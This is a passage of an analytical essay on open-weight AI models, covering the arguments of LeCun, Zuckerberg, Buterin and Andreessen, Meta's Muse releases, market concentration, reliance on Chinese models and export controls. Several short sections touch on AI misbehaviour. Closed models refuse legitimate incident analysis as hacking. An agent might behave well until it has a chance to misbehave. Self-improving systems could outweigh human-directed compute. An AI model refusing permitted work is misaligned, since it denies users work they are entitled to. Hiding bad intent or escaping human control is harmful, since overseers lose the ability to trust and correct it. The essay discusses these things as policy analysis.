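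Even by LeCun's account, coding is a large exception. Hacking is mostly coding, and an attacker finds out immediately whether an attack has worked. His view is more reassuring about biology, where someone has to do physical work in a laboratory and, as he says, AI still deals badly with the real world. But his new company, AMI Labs, is trying to build AI that deals with it well, and if it succeeds, he will need a different argument for why its models are safe to release.

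His other reason is that he believes restricting access to knowledge damages democracy more than misuse does. This belief does not depend on what models can do, so someone who expects much more capable models can still agree with him, but then has to compare two serious dangers.

### Many eyes and the black box

Like Ng, Andreessen and his firm expect many people to examine open AI models and find their flaws, as happens with open-source software. But even software doesn't always get that scrutiny. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for two years in OpenSSL, a free program that much of the internet used for encryption, because few people were checking the code.

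A further difficulty is that nobody can read a file of weights the way a programmer can read source code, which is why people call AI models black boxes. In written evidence to a committee of Britain's House of Lords in 2023, Andreessen Horowitz said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." That was not true in 2023 and is still not true three years later. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that his team was turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are proving useful, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

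Anthropic's researchers have full access to their own models' weights, so outsiders who download an open model should not expect to understand it better than those researchers understand theirs. Independent researchers can still test an open model as often as they like, study its internal activity and publish faults that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Closed labs can't verify their own models either, which weakens the case for trusting those labs.

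### A system that improves itself

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg sees one way for the balance of power to fail completely. He considers an AI system that redesigns itself to use compute more efficiently and gets at least 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Such a system could outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

Suppose the system has a share *s* of the world's compute and uses it *m* times as efficiently as everybody else. It outweighs the rest when *s* × *m* is greater than 1 − *s*, or *s* is greater than 1/(*m* + 1). If *m* is 100, slightly less than 1% of the world's compute is enough.

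Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while devoting the "significant majority" to people's own goals. But if self-improving systems got 100 times as much out of each unit of compute, a majority would be far too little. People directing 90% of the world's compute would have 90 units of effective compute, while self-improving systems with the other 10% would have 1,000. The remedy can work only if the improvements soon reach the systems that people direct, or if several self-improving systems keep one another in check. Zuckerberg mentions the second possibility but sees no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent.

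Zuckerberg relies on a handful of companies with enormous data centres at the point where he thinks the danger is greatest. He doesn't propose publishing each improvement, as an advocate of openness might be expected to, although doing so would spread the gains.

He also sees users' need to trust their agents as a safeguard. People will not give private details and important tasks to agents they don't trust, so he reasons that by the time billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved the problem of making them serve their users. But users notice ordinary failures, such as a wrong booking, and are much less likely to notice an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave. Agents built on one model would also share its hidden faults, the same problem that weakens Ng's estimate of the catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg's call for several labs with different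 values partly allows for this.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears concentrated power as much as LeCun and Zuckerberg do but takes the dangers of AI more seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he described polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would rather have a single group monopolise advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years longer for it. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His followers aren't typical of the public, but their answers show that people can fear monopoly and still want AI to slow down.

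Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence, decentralisation and democracy, among other things. He wants people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, and he doubts that markets will supply enough of them on their own. Zuckerberg also wants faster vaccines and better software security, but they differ on timing. Zuckerberg would keep releasing models while society builds its defences, while Buterin is willing to wait for the defences if he must.

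In a follow-up essay of January 2025, Buterin suggested legal liability as a first step and, if that proved too weak, an emergency brake. Large AI chips would run only while several international bodies signed a new permission each week, so these bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Because this would itself concentrate power, Buterin proposed that each permission apply to every chip or to none. The bodies could still abuse the system by stopping everyone, but they could not use it to favour one company or country.

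### Meta's releases and interests

Meta's conduct since 2024 suggests how far a company will follow the argument for openness when it becomes expensive. In his letter that year, Zuckerberg predicted that from 2025 the Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry. But *Life After Llama* recounts that critics alleged Llama 4's training data had included answers to the tests used to rank models. Meta reorganised its AI labs, and in June 2025 it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer.

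Zuckerberg became more cautious about open source at about the same time. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he still wanted to share the benefits of AI widely but wrote that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." The reorganised labs' first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

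The first of them was Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released on 10 August 2026, the day of Zuckerberg's essay. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that it came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Meta also promised to open the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

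Meta kept the promise late, on 15 October, when it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. *PyTorch's Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the promised model, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, also thinks it is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training. By then Meta had moved on to version 1.3, and three days before the release it had introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable series, whose weights it keeps closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the European Union's AI Act rewards this split through its exemption for open-source models.

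Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence than Glimmer. According to Lambert, products must display the words "Built with Muse", companies with large revenues need a separate agreement, and users must accept Meta's rules on permitted uses. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Zuckerberg had written in August that the law should protect the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe."

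Meta has been open about its commercial reasons for releasing its models. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg complained about Apple's limits on Meta's apps and said he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform again. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. He added that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little.

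That last reason no longer fully holds. Quartz (2026) reported that in July 2026 Meta began charging businesses for access to a model for the first time. Zuckerberg put the price at about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its AI with advertising revenue, while rivals that depend on subscriptions and fees cannot. Advertising also gives Meta a strong interest in what people's personal agents know about them, but Zuckerberg's August essay on the balance of power does not mention advertising, as PPC Land noticed. He does promise a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information.

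He has also changed his view of how much a lead is worth. In 2024 he argued that competition in AI was so intense that Meta would lose no great advantage by giving away any one model. In 2026 he called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". A lead that valuable would give Meta a good commercial reason to keep its best model closed and release an older one openly.

By Zuckerberg's standard, Meta is not hoarding Muse Wonder, because customers can use it through Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) service. But only people who run Muse Spark Open or Glimmer on machines they control are independent of Meta.

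## Whether open models spread power in practice

Open weights can weaken a company's control over its customers. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can switch to an open model, and this limits what closed suppliers can charge. A newcomer can also build a product on someone else's weights without paying to train a model.

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the records of the break-in by OpenAI's models, but leading closed models refused to help because their safety rules treated the work as hacking. The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). According to Lawfare, the company said the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and no sensitive data had to leave its own machines.

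The effect of open models on prices depends on how much better closed models are. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that in September 2026 companies paid an average of $0.70 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). At those prices, a closed model is worth keeping only if its better answers are worth at least an extra 57 cents per million tokens, or if switching would cost too much. They may not be worth that for summarising customer calls, but they easily could be for writing software, where one mistake can waste a day.

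Open weights have let new competitors into the market for AI coding tools without making it much less concentrated. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on an open-weight base model from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. But two suppliers take 70% of the $34 billion that companies now spend each year on AI coding tools, according to Rojas (2026) in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*.

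### The Linux comparison

LeCun and Zuckerberg both compare open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg recalled that the big computer companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system. Linux overtook them because it was cheaper and developers could change it as they liked, and he expected AI to develop the same way. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* adds that the US military and federal agencies now rely on open-source software.

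Critics reply that Linux is free, but the business built on it is concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that mostly run Linux, and Synergy Research Group estimates that the three companies took more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Nicolas (2026) makes the same point in *The moat is moot* about email and the web, whose open protocols support highly concentrated industries. When software became free, the profits went to the companies that owned the machines and had the customers, and the same could happen with free models.

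Linux still made its users less dependent on any one company. A bank that is unhappy with Amazon can move its Linux software to Google's computers or its own, and no company can take Linux away from it.

Users of open-weight models depend more on a single company than Linux users do. Programmers at many rival companies write Linux, so it would survive if any one company stopped contributing. A single company usually trains an open-weight model, and users cannot make the next version themselves without that company's data and methods. If the company stops releasing weights, as Meta did for a time, users can keep the old model, but it will gradually fall behind newer ones.

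### How far behind open models are

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, compared open and closed models on 1 September 2026. On an index that combines many tests, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one and cost 60% as much. The top four models were closed and the next four were open. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four.

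Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For closed models, this length had been doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the length doubled every three months, closed models could handle tasks about 2.8 times as long.

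The gap is small on the index but larger on some individual tests. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. On professional work that experts graded, Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 was equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. K3 did better at building websites, ranking first when it came out. Many of these results come from the developers' own tests.

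Running the best open models takes expensive hardware. Developers can compress weights to about half a byte each with a modest loss of quality. A model with 30 billion weights then takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Kimi K3, which reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights, would take up 1.4 terabytes, plus the memory it needs while running. A common server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the model would need three such servers. A newer server with eight 288-gigabyte chips could hold it alone, but costs several hundred thousand dollars.

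The best open model that Mozilla could match to a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people who want a near-frontier open model must therefore rent access to it. They still benefit because several hosting companies can offer the same weights and compete on price, whereas a closed model's developer alone decides who may sell it.

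### Who uses open models and who gets paid

Hrant Kostanyan writes in a World Economic Forum article that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through paid interfaces. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models, and took the figure from Menlo Ventures (2025), which has invested in Anthropic. Kostanyan has a reason to favor a high figure because it makes concentration look alarming, and Menlo does because it makes Anthropic look successful.

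Menlo's next report drew on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. 岳's account gives the shares for both years and describes the companies' shares as shares of spending, which is more accurate than "use" because open models are so cheap.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share of spending on model access | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI's share | 27% | 31% |
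| Google's share | 21% | 9% |
| The three together | 88% | 95% |
| Open models' share of tokens | 11% | 19% |
| Open models' share of model spending | 6% | 4% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. The three companies' shares alone contribute 2,770 in 2025 and 4,067 in 2026. Under the merger guidelines that US agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

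The rise in open models' usage is consistent with the fall in their revenue. Of every 100 million tokens in 2026, 19 million came from open models and cost about $2.50, while the other 81 million cost about $57. An advocate of openness can reasonably say that low revenue shows the price mechanism working, because customers got more tokens for less money. But revenue also pays for the next generation of models, and nearly all of it went to three closed developers.

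Competition has replaced one closed market leader with another. According to Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025), OpenAI's share of the business market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by the middle of 2025, and Anthropic took the lead. Meta's open-weight Llama models had only 9%.

Open models look much stronger on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models there in August 2026 were open. 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that, as of the week to 1 November, Chinese models had handled more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row. OpenRouter is designed to make switching between models easy, so its customers are more likely to switch than a large company with a contract.

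Most companies don't yet make full use of the freedom that open weights give them. In a survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Developers most often complained about the cost of infrastructure. Menlo found that only 10% of AI developers trained models further, and 91% of those relied on outside partners, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

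### Dependence on Chinese models

Menlo estimates that Chinese models accounted for 89% of what American companies spent on open models in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi alone accounted for 61%, and Llama, the most popular American open model, for 7%. Spending on open models is therefore about as concentrated as spending on closed ones, though a user who has downloaded Kimi depends on Moonshot much less than a Claude customer depends on Anthropic.

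The Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China consider this dependence dangerous. Their November 2026 report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argue that China is subsidising models to create the same dependence. They point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a similar strategy in which China gives the weights away and sells the products around them.

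The committees' evidence is less alarming than the comparison. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid any Chinese developer. DoorDash told investigators that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). For most of these uses, companies can therefore leave a developer, as advocates of openness promise.

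Customers are also less exposed to price increases from the developer of an open model than from a closed supplier. Mozilla recorded the first rise in an open model's list price in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level. But DeepSeek cannot raise the cost of running weights that customers already have, and other hosts can undercut it where the licence allows.

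The chairmen's concern about influence is harder to answer. They write that a company that adopts a model also takes on its developers' priorities and assumptions, which is close to LeCun's worry about biased assistants. Users may not know whose model they have. Anysphere's use of Moonshot's model became public only after an independent developer identified it. Andreessen, who fears Chinese dominance, has a related problem, since adopters in the free market he trusts have mostly chosen Chinese open models. He could answer that Americans should build better ones, which the chairmen also recommend.

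### What a lag of months is worth

Comparisons of open and closed models cover only what companies have released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that both companies have far more powerful unreleased models. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

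If a company's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, open models trail the company's best by 8.4 months instead of 4.4. At the rate of progress Mozilla gives, those internal models could handle tasks almost three times as long as the best open model could. The four-month figure is an illustration, since nobody outside the companies can measure the internal lead.

Whether a lead of several months over open models matters depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that wants an assistant in its own language loses little by using a model that is several months old, so open models could still provide the variety of assistants LeCun hopes for. In hacking, even a short lead can be decisive. In AI research, the lead could also grow, because a company with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner.

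So far, even abilities that companies withhold have spread quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By September, according to the House report, an American developer had found that the newest open model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. This supports the advocates' claim that closed companies cannot keep an advantage for long. But the chairmen accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers for distillation. If that is how Chinese developers have kept up, they could fall further behind any company that stops selling access to its best models.

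### Compute, data and distribution

In a 2024 *Nature* article, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against the third premise. They accept that open models can be more transparent, reusable and adaptable than closed ones, but argue that this is not enough to make access democratic or competition meaningful, because building and using AI also takes compute, data, human labour and software tools. A few companies control much of this, and releasing weights does not redistribute it.

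Their argument also explains how a company can gain power from openness. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of tools for building AI, and later handed it over to an independent foundation. Developers who learn PyTorch produce work that Meta can easily adopt, and they are easier for Meta to hire. A large company can also offer a new model to its existing customers on the day it is released, while a start-up with the same weights still has to find customers.

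Other critics reach similar conclusions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, reject the idea that open weights alone will secure innovation, accountability and wider access. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, expects customisable models to spread throughout the economy while a few companies build the frontier systems and help write the rules for them.

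Advocates can answer that closed models leave compute, data and distribution just as concentrated, and also concentrate control of the weights. A hospital that runs an open model on a rented server still depends on the server's owner, but it can switch to another provider and keep its model. Compute also gets cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 fell about sixtyfold in 45 months. Distillation spreads some of the benefit of expensive training data, although companies that sell closed models object to it.

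Kostanyan goes further and argues that openness keeps every layer of the industry competitive. This is convincing for applications and hosting, but much less so for chips. Cheaper models increase demand for the chips that run them, and a free model does not help Nvidia's rivals make better ones. Cheaper compute does not close the gap at the frontier either, because the richest companies can also buy more of it.

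### Andreessen's 2 percent

Andreessen expects the profit motive, as well as open weights, to spread the benefits of AI. In the 2023 a16z essay, he argues that the owner of a technology earns the most by selling it to as many people as possible, so greed alone will put AI in everyone's hands. His example is Tesla, which began with an expensive sports car and used the profits to develop cheaper models.

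This argument has held up well for chatbots, which more than a billion people now use, often for free. It is weaker for a model that can do a researcher's work. Tesla could not have become rich by keeping all its cars, but an AI company might earn more by using its best model to design drugs or software than by selling competitors access to it. Mills describes such a plan, in which companies would sell outsiders products made with frontier models but keep the models to themselves. Even a company that sells access to everyone controls its closed model and can change the terms.

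In the manifesto, Andreessen adds that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create and that the rest goes to society. The figure comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the benefits of new technology in American business, excluding farming, between 1948 and 2001. That average covers a period when competitors usually copied successful products. Andreessen cannot use it to show that AI companies will face the same competition, because that is the point in dispute.

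Even if the figure holds for AI, customers could receive 98% of the value and still have less say over state AI laws than the companies do. Suppose AI creates $5 trillion of value a year. Two percent of that is $100 billion, and if three companies receive most of it, each has an enormous income. One-thousandth of that $100 billion would match the $100 million in pledges that Leading the Future had when it began its campaign against those laws.

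### Market power and political power

A company has market power when it can raise prices or impose terms because its customers have no alternative, and political power when it can shape what governments do. Open weights reduce market power by giving customers an alternative, but they don't stop a company from spending its profits on elections or advising the officials who write the rules. Companies that release open models can do this too, as Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have shown.

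Open weights also limit the power of governments. The export controls of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline, but no order could have removed an open model from the computers that already held it. This protects people from a government that abuses its power, but it also prevents a well-run government from withdrawing a dangerous model. Open weights do not favour citizens over states, because a developer cannot refuse a military customer once the weights are public. China's army asked suppliers in July to build DeepSeek into a cyber training facility, IANS reported, and a separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

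Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban could work because people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google and Microsoft servers, all of which US law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks export controls can work after a model's weights are published, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

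The effect of a ban on open models would depend heavily on their size. Running a 1.4-terabyte model takes servers that few people own, and American cloud companies would obey a ban, though foreign ones might not. A 15-gigabyte model fits on a thumb drive and runs offline on a laptop, so the police would have little chance of finding it. A ban would therefore work best against the open models closest to the frontier, which also put the most pressure on closed developers. Small models are the hardest for any government or company to control, but they are much less capable.
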